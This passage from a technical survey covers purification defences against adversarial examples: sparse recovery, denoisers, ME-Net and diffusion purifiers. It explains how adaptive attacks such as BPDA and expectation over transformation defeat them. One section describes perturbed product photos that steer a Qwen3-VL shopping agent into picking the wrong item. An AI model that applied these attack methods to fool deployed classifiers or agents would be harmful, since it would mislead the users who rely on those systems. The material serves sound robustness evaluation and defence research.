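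The same reasoning extends to deep networks when changes to the image are small. Many networks consist of linear steps and switches, such as units that output zero for negative inputs. As long as few switches flip, the network behaves like a linear classifier whose weights depend on the image. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, use this approximation to extend the defence to networks and to design an attack on them that beats the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

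Experiments on photographs fit the idea that attacks survive in the part of the image that a defence keeps. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) restricts the attacker to low-frequency changes, which compression and smoothing mostly preserve. This restriction gives the attacker no advantage against undefended ImageNet networks. But the low-frequency attacks work roughly as well on networks with leading preprocessing defences or adversarial training as they do on undefended ones. The paper suggests that these defences remove little of the vulnerability at low frequencies. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes a similar pattern in diffusion models, which shrink changes that lead away from natural-looking images but largely preserve changes from one natural-looking image to another.

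### Why a few pixels give the attacker less control

An L0 attacker has less control than an L2 attacker over how much of a change falls on the kept coefficients. Changing a pixel affects many coefficients at once, and the uncertainty principle behind Theorem 2.2 limits how much of the change can fall on any k of them. For a Fourier transform, at most a fraction √(kt/n) of the length of a t-pixel change can fall on k coefficients. With k = 40 and n = 784, that is at most 23 percent for a one-pixel change, no more than for random noise on average, while an L2 attacker can put 100 percent there.

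The limit weakens quickly as the attacker changes more pixels, rising from 45 percent for four pixels to 87 percent for 15. For the cosine transform that Bafna and colleagues used, the limits are up to twice as high, so no restriction is guaranteed at 15 pixels.

An L0 budget also doesn't limit the length of the change, so the attacker could compensate by making it enormous. Even 5 percent of the energy of such a change would ruin a compressed image, which is why compression alone fails, as Bafna and colleagues point out. Iterative hard thresholding counters these changes by subtracting pixels that stand out. The attacker therefore needs a change that is large enough to affect the classifier but that the algorithm mistakes for part of the image.

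### How small errors grow inside a network

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found that a recovery map can remove most of an attack, as measured in pixels, without improving accuracy. They trained two networks to remove attacks from ImageNet pictures by matching the clean image pixel by pixel. One was an autoencoder, which compresses the picture through a narrow layer and rebuilds it. The other was a U-net, which adds connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. They attacked the classifier with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel and then applied the denoisers.

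| Denoiser | Pixel error on attacked images | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |

On attacked images, the U-net removed more than 60 percent of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error as the U-net but raised accuracy to 36.7 percent. On clean images, the U-net's output had a pixel error of 0.0150, almost as much as on attacked images, yet the classifier was right 75.3 percent of the time. The size of the error alone therefore cannot explain the failures.

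To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the network's internal responses to the clean and denoised versions of 30 images, layer by layer. The difference started small but grew through the layers, and at the top layer it was close to the difference caused by the original attack. Gaussian noise caused a much smaller difference there. They called this growth the error amplification effect and then trained the denoiser to match the clean image's logits instead of its pixels. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2 percent. The new reconstructions had more pixel error than the attacked images, because the denoiser added changes that helped the classifier.

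A related version won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. But Liao and colleagues had tested it with static attacks, computed without the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together, and reduced accuracy to zero with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel. The denoiser had learned to keep the logits steady under the attacks in its training set, but an attacker who included it in the calculation found other attacks that changed them.

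The observation that disturbances grow through the network has held up better than the defence. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compares the effects of attacks and of Gaussian noise with matching statistics on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Attacks disturb the network's internal responses more than the noise does, and the disturbance is generally larger in deeper layers. This disturbance remains significant even when the attack is a quarter as strong. A recovery map that shrank the attacker's change by 75 percent could therefore leave much of its effect in place.

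Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, found that the growth is usually abrupt. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, they compared how much a difference grows from one layer to the next under attacks and under harmless image transformations. At least one step exceeded the harmless range in 88 percent of attacked images, compared with 4 percent of harmlessly transformed images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70 percent of the growth summed over all steps. The attacked images had not passed through a recovery map, so these results support the mechanism that Liao and colleagues proposed but do not test it on residuals.

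### Rare wrong labels and random starts

Bafna and colleagues accept that some points within δ of the target may have the wrong label and that an attacker could try to make the recovery map output one of them. They say there are few such points and propose to avoid them by starting iterative hard thresholding from random guesses instead of zeros. They argue that the output would then vary from run to run and would very probably not be one of the mislabeled points. They add that Theorem 2.2 still holds with random starts.

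The claim that only a small number of points are misclassified is given without proof, and it cannot be literally true. The Lipschitz bound also helps the attacker. If a network with L = 10 assigns a point to the wrong class with a margin of 2, every point within 0.14 of it gets the wrong label too. That region contains infinitely many points, so the claim has to mean that misclassified points fill a small share of the volume.

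Even if misclassified points fill only a small share of the error ball, the set of points within δ of the target, an attacker who searches for them may still succeed. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and passes halfway between the target and the edge of the ball. If the ball has 40 dimensions, one for each kept coefficient, about one point in 3,000 lies beyond the boundary. If it has 784 dimensions, the share is less than one in 10⁵⁰, and random sampling would almost never find such a point. But the boundary is δ/2 from the target in both cases, so an attacker who knows the gradient and can steer the residual only needs to push it that far in the right direction.

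Wrong labels may also be less rare among low-frequency changes, which compression tends to keep. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricts two existing attacks to low frequencies. These attacks use only the classifier's outputs, and the restriction greatly reduces the number of queries they need. A possible reason is that harmful directions are much denser among low-frequency changes.

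Random starts help only if they spread the outputs, and Theorem 2.2 doesn't guarantee any spread. It guarantees that every output lies within δ of the target, which can hold even if all the outputs are identical. For an exactly sparse image that meets the theorem's condition, every start leads to exact recovery in the limit, so the outputs converge to the same image. In the four-pixel example, the image is only approximately sparse, but a different start still leads to the same result. Starting from a coefficient of 1 and a corruption of 2, instead of zero for both, gives coefficients of 2.5, 1.7 and 2.075 in the first three rounds, and the coefficient converges to 1.933, as before.

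Once the algorithm's choice of coefficients and pixels stops changing, and as long as they overlap little, the remaining rounds converge to a single point that depends on the input and not on the start. A random start can therefore change the result only by leading to a different selection. If several selections are possible, the attacker can look for a change to the image that works for most of them. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can succeed even with a change that rarely works. If one start in a hundred gives the wrong label, a hundred attempts are enough on average.

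Studies of purification suggest that a single attack can work across much more variation than this. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks computed on one purifier also worked on purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion, all with the same classifier behind them. The average success rate was 80.4 percent at 4/255 per pixel. These purifiers differ from one another far more than different random starts of one algorithm do.

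Randomness can still make an attack harder to find. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* divides the measured robustness of a diffusion purifier into a part that remains when the random numbers are fixed and a part that comes from randomness misdirecting the attacker's search. Averaging gradients over many runs does not remove the second part, and researchers disagree about whether to count it. That part does help a defender who draws fresh random numbers for every image, because the attacker cannot know them in advance. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a purifier without randomness, takes the stricter view and reports that random purifiers commonly lose robustness when the attacker fully knows the process.

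Bafna and colleagues ran all their experiments on the sparse Fourier defence from the fixed start at zero, so there are no measurements to settle the matter for that defence. They doubted that anyone could design an attack against it, since the recovery map is not differentiable.

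## How does an attacker who knows the recovery map defeat it?

An attacker who knows the recovery map looks for a change to the input that makes the classifier wrong after reconstruction. This is an ordinary gradient attack on f(R(x + e)) instead of f(x + e). If R has no usable gradient or makes random choices, the attacker needs an approximation, and two standard ones have been enough against most of the defences below. Tramèr and colleagues needed neither against the sparse Fourier defence, where they ran an existing attack through the defence and had to change about as many pixels as on an undefended classifier.

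### The gradient of the whole system

At each step, the attacker needs to know how a small change to the input affects the loss. The chain rule splits the answer into two factors:

gradient at the input = Jᵀg.

Here g is the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction R(x + e), and J is the matrix of derivatives of R, which describes how each input pixel affects each reconstructed pixel. A static attacker leaves out J and uses the classifier's gradient at x + e, although the defended classifier receives R(x + e) instead.

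Including J keeps the attacker from wasting the budget on changes that R would erase. For plain compression with a fixed selection of coefficients, J is the projection P onto those coefficients, so the gradient is Pg and compression leaves every step unchanged. The adaptive L2 attacker used this direction against the linear classifier.

If R consists of operations with known derivatives, standard machine-learning software computes Jᵀg automatically. An attacker facing any recovery defence can therefore start by writing R in such software, placing it before f and running an ordinary attack on the combination. Tramèr and colleagues recommend including preprocessing in the attack whenever possible and adding complexity only if the simple version fails.

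### The attack on the sparse Fourier defence

The recovery map of Bafna and colleagues is differentiable except where two coefficients are tied, though they thought it was not. Iterative hard thresholding keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so a coefficient that drops out of the top k jumps to zero. This happens only at a tie. Everywhere else, a small change passes through the kept coefficients in full and has no effect on the discarded ones. Each round is therefore linear for small changes, and so is the whole algorithm.

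In the four-pixel example, as long as the algorithm treats the third pixel as corrupt, the recovered coefficient converges to two thirds of the sum of the other three pixels, which is ⅔ × (1.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 1.933. Its derivative is ⅔ for each of those three pixels and zero for the third. This tells an attacker that making the bright third pixel brighter has no effect, but changing the other pixels still changes the coefficient.

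Tramèr and colleagues started from the defenders' code and rewrote the recovery algorithm as a differentiable layer in front of the classifier. They reported that this took little work because all the algorithm's components were differentiable. They then ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the layer and classifier together without further changes, allowing up to 500 steps of gradient descent before each decision about which pixels to freeze. Bafna and colleagues had used the same attack but computed it without the recovery map.

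The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues considered the difference within the margin of error. Their attack was a quick version that accepts any wrong label. Trying each wrong label in turn would have taken ten times as long but changed fewer pixels, so 14.8 probably overstates how many pixels an attacker with more time would need to change.

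This result is hard to reconcile with the claim of more than 75 percent accuracy at 55 changed pixels. If the median attack changes about 15 pixels, accuracy under a 15-pixel budget can be only about half, and a larger budget can only lower it. Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2019 that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. The typical attack changed well under 25, so most of the attacked images probably still showed the original digit.

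The attack doesn't contradict Theorem 2.2, since 28 by 28 images don't meet the theorem's condition even for one changed pixel. It does show that, for these images, the accuracy that recovery had restored depended on the attacker ignoring the recovery map. Tramèr and colleagues report no attack on the patchwise version for photographs.

### Maps without a useful gradient

Some recovery maps do lack a useful gradient. If R rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so the derivative is zero and the attacker cannot use it to decide which way to change the pixel. Tramèr and colleagues leave readers to work out whether rounding the output of iterative hard thresholding would have saved the sparse Fourier defence.

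Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues. The attacker runs the real recovery map R to get the reconstruction and the loss, but replaces R with a differentiable function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient. Because a recovery map should return something close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function. J then disappears from the formula, and the attacker uses g, the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction.

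In the rounding example, g might indicate that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The attacker brightens the pixel from 0.42 in small steps, and once it passes 0.45 the output jumps to 0.5. No single step uses a correct gradient, but the direction is right on average. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its own gradients are approximate. They also found that the attacker has to keep the real map in the forward calculation. Replacing it there too made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

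BPDA with the identity as the replacement defeated the JPEG compression and 3-bit rounding that Guo and colleagues had proposed. Athalye and colleagues picked a random wrong label for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and made the defended classifier output that label every time, which is harder than causing just any error.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" also attacked two early defences based on generative models. One of them, PixelDefend, uses a model that assigns probabilities to images and searches near the submitted image for the most probable one. The PixelDefend paper reported 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. It dismissed an attack on the full system because the gradient shrinks towards zero over the long calculation and takes a lot of computation. BPDA avoids computing that gradient, and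 it cut accuracy to 9 percent. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

Defense-GAN, which searches for the generator output closest to the submitted image, held up better because its search makes errors. Athalye and colleagues looked for attacks among the generator's own outputs and found images that were close to MNIST originals but got the wrong label. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged, because they are already generator outputs, and its accuracy against this attack would be zero. The real Defense-GAN often returns a different image, so the attack failed. A second attack, which used BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55 percent.

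An attack can therefore fail just because the attacker's gradient was poor. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of this. A single large step may work better than many small ones, or random guessing may find errors that the gradient attack missed. Accuracy may also stay above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit, even though such an attacker could submit a different picture. They also don't count the time an attack takes as robustness, since a defence that takes ten seconds to fool may be no more robust than one that takes one second.

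### When the identity is a poor replacement

BPDA needs a replacement that responds to changes in the input as R does. The identity meets this requirement if R adds the same faint pattern to every image, because the two maps have exactly the same derivatives, even though R never returns its input. The identity can be a poor replacement for compression, which can erase most of the attacker's change while returning nearly the same image.

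The linear classifier's gradient is w everywhere, so BPDA with the identity perturbs the input along w, as the static attack does. In the earlier example with random weights, this would achieve only 5.1 percent of the undefended shift in score, although 23 percent is possible. Using the projection P instead of the identity would achieve the full 23 percent. The gap shrinks if the defender trains the classifier on compressed images, because the weights then lie mostly in the kept coefficients and w is close to Pw.

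*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* concludes that the identity is a reasonable replacement for filters and compression but a bad one for diffusion purifiers, based on maps of how several purifiers change a clean image. A mean filter, a Gaussian filter and JPEG leave the image's structure mostly intact, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even though there is no attack to remove.

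The same study compares two attacks on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. One uses this shortcut, replacing the purifier's gradient with the identity, and the other uses the real gradient. Both average over five random draws per step and may change each value by up to 4/255. The attacked images then go through other purifiers, all in front of the same ImageNet classifier. The table gives the percentage of 500 images that the classifier got wrong.

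| Purifier in front of the classifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Identity in place of the gradient | Real gradient of the small purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter with noise | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0 | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 6.0 | 22.6 | 69.6 |
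| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

Using the identity lowers the attack's success rate by 14 to 28 points against the filters and JPEG, and by 27 to 48 points against the diffusion purifiers. This broadly fits the explanation, but SSNI is an exception, since the identity attack fooled it more often than it fooled JPEG. The comparison is also indirect because all the attacks went through the small diffusion purifier. The JPEG row therefore shows how well they transfer to JPEG, not how well the identity replaces JPEG's own gradient. Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, since they attacked JPEG itself in earlier work and brought accuracy to zero.

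Whatever the explanation, an evaluator who attacks a diffusion purifier using BPDA, with the identity as the backward pass, can badly overestimate its robustness. Against DiffPure, an attack using the real gradient of a different purifier did four times as much damage as BPDA with the identity.

### Random maps and ME-Net

A random recovery map gives a different reconstruction, and so a different gradient, each time it runs. An attack that follows the gradient of a single run may fail on the next one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n runs:

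average gradient = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients of the loss for f(R₁(x + e)), …, f(Rₙ(x + e)),

where R₁ to Rₙ are the recovery map with different random choices. The attacker doesn't need to know which random numbers the defender will draw, only how the defender draws them. If R also lacks a useful gradient, BPDA supplies an approximate gradient for each run before the averaging.

Attacks that use EOT can be very reliable. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at a random position. Its designers had called an attack on the full range of choices "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack on a sample of those choices left 32.8 percent accuracy. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten runs. An attacker could use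 the same kind of attack against the random starts that Bafna and colleagues suggested for their algorithm.

ME-Net is the more instructive case because its designers had tried hard to attack it. The defence deletes a random set of pixels and fills the gaps by matrix completion. The version that Tramèr and colleagues studied most closely uses universal singular value thresholding (USVT), which splits the image into simple row-and-column patterns and keeps only the strong ones. The designers trained the classifier on many reconstructions of each training image. In use, the system draws one random mask of pixels to delete for each input.

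The designers tested ME-Net with BPDA, using the identity, and restarted the attack from several points. They also devised two other attacks. One computed a change for the reconstructed image and added it to the original, and the other restricted the gradient to broad image structures. Both did worse than plain BPDA, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the two attacks were poorly suited to the defence. None of the attacks averaged the gradient over masks, and restarting is a poor substitute because each run still follows a noisy gradient at every step.

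Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the BPDA attack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, and got accuracies similar to the published ones. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step.

| Version of ME-Net | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| USVT | 35% | 15% |
| USVT with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear-norm minimization | not reported | 13% |

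Nuclear-norm minimization, another way to fill in the missing pixels, takes about a second per image. Tramèr and colleagues reused the attack they had developed for USVT without adapting it further, so 13 percent may still overstate the defense's robustness.

With adversarial training but no recovery map, the same network keeps more than 40 percent accuracy. Adding ME-Net lowers this to 32 percent, although it had appeared to add robustness under the weaker attack. ME-Net's adversarial training used only attacks generated with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that this explains the lower accuracy, because a classifier trained on weak attacks doesn't learn to resist strong ones.

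The attack didn't reduce ME-Net's accuracy to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason. They first checked whether the identity was a fair replacement and found that USVT's output was roughly the image with the pixels still missing. They tried using the exact gradient for the random mask and the identity only for USVT, but this attack did slightly worse. Then they removed the recovery step and attacked the classifier by itself. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10 percent, although its designers had never trained it on attacked images. Training on images with missing pixels had made the classifier somewhat robust. Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from the classifier rather than from recovering the input.

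Randomness also made ME-Net less reliable on clean images, because an unlucky mask could cause it to mislabel an image it otherwise classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this instability made reliable attacks harder to find. If they are right, part of the attacker's difficulty comes from an instability that also causes errors for ordinary users.

### Screenshots read by agents

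The same weakness appears in current systems that read web pages. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested defences for a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model that takes images and text. The agent sees a rendered page with five products and must choose the one the user asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the agent pick it. The attacker may change each pixel value in that photo by up to 64/255, which is visible, but human annotators could still recognise the products.

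The first attacker knew the model but not the defence, so the attack was static. It was still demanding, because Lin and colleagues prepared eight changes for each page, three of them built to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur, and scored each defence on the change that worked best against it. Without a defence, at least one change made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 28 percent. Saving the page as a JPEG at quality 60 raised accuracy to 40.0 percent, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 raised it to 39.6 percent.

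The second attacker also knew the defence and ran 60 more steps through it on the same page. Lin and colleagues used BPDA for JPEG and averaged over two noise draws per step for the random defences. Accuracy fell to 8.3 percent with JPEG and 12.1 percent with noise. The uncertainty is large with 60 pages, but the 95 percent intervals before and after don't overlap for either defence. The undefended agent did not face the extra 60 steps, so these figures don't mean that JPEG makes the agent easier to fool than no defence.

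Lin and colleagues cite a similar result from PRAC, an earlier study of attacks on agents, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-VL from 93.3 to 21.6 percent. Optimizing the attack through JPEG raised the rate to 53.3 percent. JPEG still gave some protection, so an informed attacker may remove more or less of it depending on the attack's budget and strength.

An attacker can also gain from a rough guess about the defence. In a second task, the agent answers questions about text in photographs, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Lin and colleagues first used attacks built to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. A defender who compressed at quality 20, outside that range, kept 66.9 percent accuracy. When they added one attack built for qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy dropped to 57.1 percent. The attacker did not need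 to know the exact quality, only to include it in the range. At quality 50, just outside the original range, the extra attack made almost no difference. Stronger compression had therefore looked better partly because the attacker had not prepared for it.

A diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer lost about as many points on the shopping pages as JPEG and noise did, but it started much higher. A fast version with four denoising steps fell from 87.5 to 57.5 percent when the attacker knew about it. Lin and colleagues treat such figures as upper bounds. When they extended the attack from 60 to 180 steps and added a restart on 20 of the pages, a simpler diffusion purifier lost another 15 points, so the shorter attack had ended too early to show the full loss.

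## Do diffusion models bring an attacked image back to the clean one?

Diffusion purifiers usually leave an image farther from the clean original than the attack did. On small photographs, purification more than triples the distance. These systems still give some protection because they shrink the difference an attack makes and their randomness makes a good attack harder to find.

### How DiffPure works

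Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the model for most later purifiers. It takes a diffusion model that has already learned to remove noise from clean images and uses it in two steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the submitted image x + e. The result is √α · (x + e) + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is random noise with standard deviation 1. As time t runs from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 towards 0, and DiffPure stops at a chosen time t*.
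2. Run the process backwards from t* to 0. In each small step, a network estimates the noise in the image, and the sampler removes some of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

The classifier then labels the result. The diffusion model's training involves neither the classifier nor any attack.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. For these images, Nie and colleagues usually set t* to about 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this keeps 95 percent of the image's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41/255 to each value. That is about five times the maximum change of 8/255 per value in the standard CIFAR-10 attack.

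### What the theorems show

The main theorem of Nie and colleagues compares the whole distribution of clean images with that of attacked images. Adding noise brings the two distributions closer, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when they are identical. The divergence keeps falling as t grows, and they conclude that the noise gradually washes out the attack.

This result does not guarantee anything about a single image. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and an attacker swaps every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat. The clean and attacked distributions are identical before anyone adds noise, yet every image now shows the wrong animal. No small attack could do this, but the example shows that the distributions can match even when the individual images don't. *NADD*, by Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee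 that the purified image keeps its class.

The theorem also doesn't show how much of the attack is left at t* = 0.1. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports an average L2 length of 1.08 for attacks of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. After the first step of DiffPure, the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image therefore still differ by about 1.02 on average, while the noise along the direction of that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.16. Someone who had both originals could tell which one a noisy image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. The noise is large in total because it affects 3,072 values, but it barely hides the attack, so the reverse process has to remove most of it.

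A second theorem does cover single images. With high probability,

‖R(x + e) − x‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + (a term for the noise) + (a term for the network's corrections),

where both extra terms grow with t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, when DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged, so it cannot show that purification brings the image any closer. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the noise term alone is at least 13, about twelve times the average length of the attack.

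### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content that the classifier needs. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) describes the same trade-off. When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.0 to 89.0 percent. Accuracy under a BPDA attack with averaging rose from 77.4 to 81.4 percent, though stronger attacks have since produced much lower accuracy. At higher noise levels, robust accuracy fell too. The best t* ranged from 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the type of attack.

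The right amount of noise also depends on the task. A classifier that only had to detect eyeglasses in portraits kept almost 94 percent clean accuracy at t* = 0.5, five times the CIFAR-10 setting. Glasses remain recognisable after the purifier has redrawn much of the face, but that much redrawing may erase the difference between two similar animals.

### Distance from the clean image

Nie and colleagues looked at purified portraits and observed that they "match the clean images". Liu and Wei tested this on CIFAR-10. They attacked each image with changes of up to 8/255, purified it and measured its distance from the original. They also measured structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. This measure is useful because shifting a picture by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, even though a viewer would hardly notice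 the shift.

| Purifier | L2 distance before | L2 distance after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (noise in both directions) | 1.08 | 3.64 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only (skips the first step) | 1.15 | 3.08 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM (no fresh noise while denoising) | 1.08 | 2.81 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

All three purifiers moved the attacked image farther from the clean one by both measures. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

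Denoising removes most of the noise that the first step added. With DDPM, the distance to the clean image was about 9.0 after that step and 3.6 at the end. But the remaining error is larger than the attack and depends little on it. When Liu and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of about the same length, the final distance was again 3.6. Purification brought an image closer to the clean one only when the disturbance was larger than the purifier's own error. For example, an image with random noise of length 8.0 ended up 5.3 from the clean one.

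The purified images could still be closer to clean images as a collection, as the main theorem suggests. Liu and Wei checked this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's responses to two sets of images. Purification reduced the FID, but a lower FID didn't reliably mean more robustness. Increasing the reverse-only purifier from 20 to 150 steps raised the FID from 0.150 to 0.201, but it also raised accuracy under attack from 3.5 to 43.0 percent. FID is only a rough substitute for the divergence in the theorem, but these results are still evidence against matching distributions as the main explanation.

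### Contraction around a different image

Liu and Wei found a better explanation by fixing the purifier's random numbers, so that every image received the same noise. They purified random points at an average distance of 1.00 from a clean image, and the outputs lay at an average distance of 0.24 from their own centre. When the purifier drew new random numbers each time, that distance rose to 3.28, and it was almost as large when every run started from the same image. The random draws contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the differences between the inputs did.

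Each set of random numbers therefore moves the clean image x to a different image R(x), and nearby images land close to R(x). As with any recovery map, an attack can't change the label if the recovery error stays below the robust radius, but here the target is R(x) instead of x. The distance from R(x) to x doesn't matter as long as the classifier labels R(x) correctly, which it often but not always does. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 94.8 percent on its own and about 86 percent after DDPM purification.

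These purifiers therefore don't bring an attacked image close to the clean one, and a correct label doesn't require them to. DDIM's outputs were the closest to the originals, but at 100 steps it was the least robust of the three. How strongly a purifier shrinks small changes predicts its robustness much better than how close its outputs are to the originals. The table shows how much of a small random change remains after purification, and the accuracy under attack with fixed random numbers.

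| Purifier and number of steps | Share of a random change that remains | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| DDPM, 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| DDIM, 100 | 28% | 10.9% |
| DDPM, 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| DDPM, 150 | 20% | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only, 100 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Reverse-only, 150 | 18% | 43.0% |

Different purifiers with similar contraction have similar accuracy. Liu and Wei explain this by how large a change the classifier can tolerate. If purification shrinks an attack of 8/255 to 23 percent of its size, the classifier faces something like an attack of 1.8/255. They measured how large an attack on the purified clean images had to be to fool the classifier, and used this to predict accuracy from contraction alone. The predictions for 100 steps were close to the measured accuracies: 26.0 percent against a measured 23.7 for DDPM, 40.9 against 34.9 for reverse-only, and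 10.6 against 10.9 for DDIM.

But the measured contraction is an average over random changes, and an attacker can look for a direction that contracts less. Liu and Wei use a simple model with Gaussian data to show why such directions exist. Each denoising step moves the image towards more probable values, which multiplies a change in a given direction by 1 − h/σ², where h is the step size and σ² is the variance of natural images in that direction. With h = 0.001, 98 percent of a change remains after 20 steps in a direction with variance 1, but only 12 percent remains in a direction with variance 0.01.

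Suppose that 40 of 3,072 directions have the larger variance and the others have the smaller one. A random change shrinks to about 16 percent of its length, because very little of it falls in those 40 directions. An attacker who puts the whole change in those 40 directions keeps 98 percent of its length, so there is almost no protection against this attack, even though the average shrinkage would suggest strong protection.

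The attacker still needs one of the preserved directions to cross a decision boundary within the budget. Turning a cat into a convincing dog may take a much larger change than 8/255 allows. The predictions were fairly accurate, which suggests that average contraction is a useful guide for these classifiers. Two of the three were too high, as expected if attacks find directions that contract less. A certificate would need a bound on the contraction in every direction, which sampling random changes cannot provide.

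### Two sources of measured robustness

Liu and Wei also measured how much of a purifier's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing its random numbers.

| Attack on DDPM, CIFAR-10, 100 steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, unknown random numbers | 71.9% |
| PGD averaged over 15 draws (EOT), unknown random numbers | 59.3% |
| PGD, known random numbers | 23.7% |

Under ordinary PGD, only 23.7 of the 71.9 points remain when the attacker knows the random numbers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 29.5 percent. The ImageNet tests used BPDA because exact gradients took too much computation. BPDA is often weak against diffusion purifiers, so even 29.5 percent may be too high.

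To check that the mismatch in random numbers explains the difference, Liu and Wei computed attacks for one fixed set of numbers and tested them on another. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4 percent, roughly what ordinary PGD gives against a purifier with unknown random numbers. They also compared the attacks' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Attacks computed for different random numbers had an average similarity of 0.08. EOT, which averages over draws, produced attacks with a similarity of 0.17 to the attack for known numbers, so even these were nearly perpendicular to it.

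An early experiment by Nie and colleagues fits this account. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, clean accuracy barely changed, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6 to 39.9 percent. Part of that drop may have a different cause, because in Liu and Wei's tests deterministic denoising also shrank changes to the input less than random denoising did.

Liu and Wei attribute the extra accuracy under unknown random numbers to poor attack gradients, but this may be only part of the explanation. An attack can fail because the attacker searched badly, or because no single change works for most random draws. Some of the extra accuracy clearly came from poor search, since averaging alone removed 12.6 points, and Lee and Kim reduced a similar version of DiffPure to 46.8 percent with a stronger attack. But the low similarity between attacks suggests that even a perfect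 attacker would do worse without knowing the random numbers. The measurements don't show how much each cause contributes.

### Keeping the output at a chosen distance

In *NADD*, Nguyen and colleagues propose Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence, which aims to produce an output close enough to the submitted image to keep its content but far enough away not to rebuild the attack. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 16, many times the range of pixel values, which hides almost all of the picture. To restore the content, the purifier pulls the result towards a target near the submitted image during the early denoising steps. The target lies in a random direction from that image, at a distance between a minimum and a maximum, so the possible targets form a ring around it.

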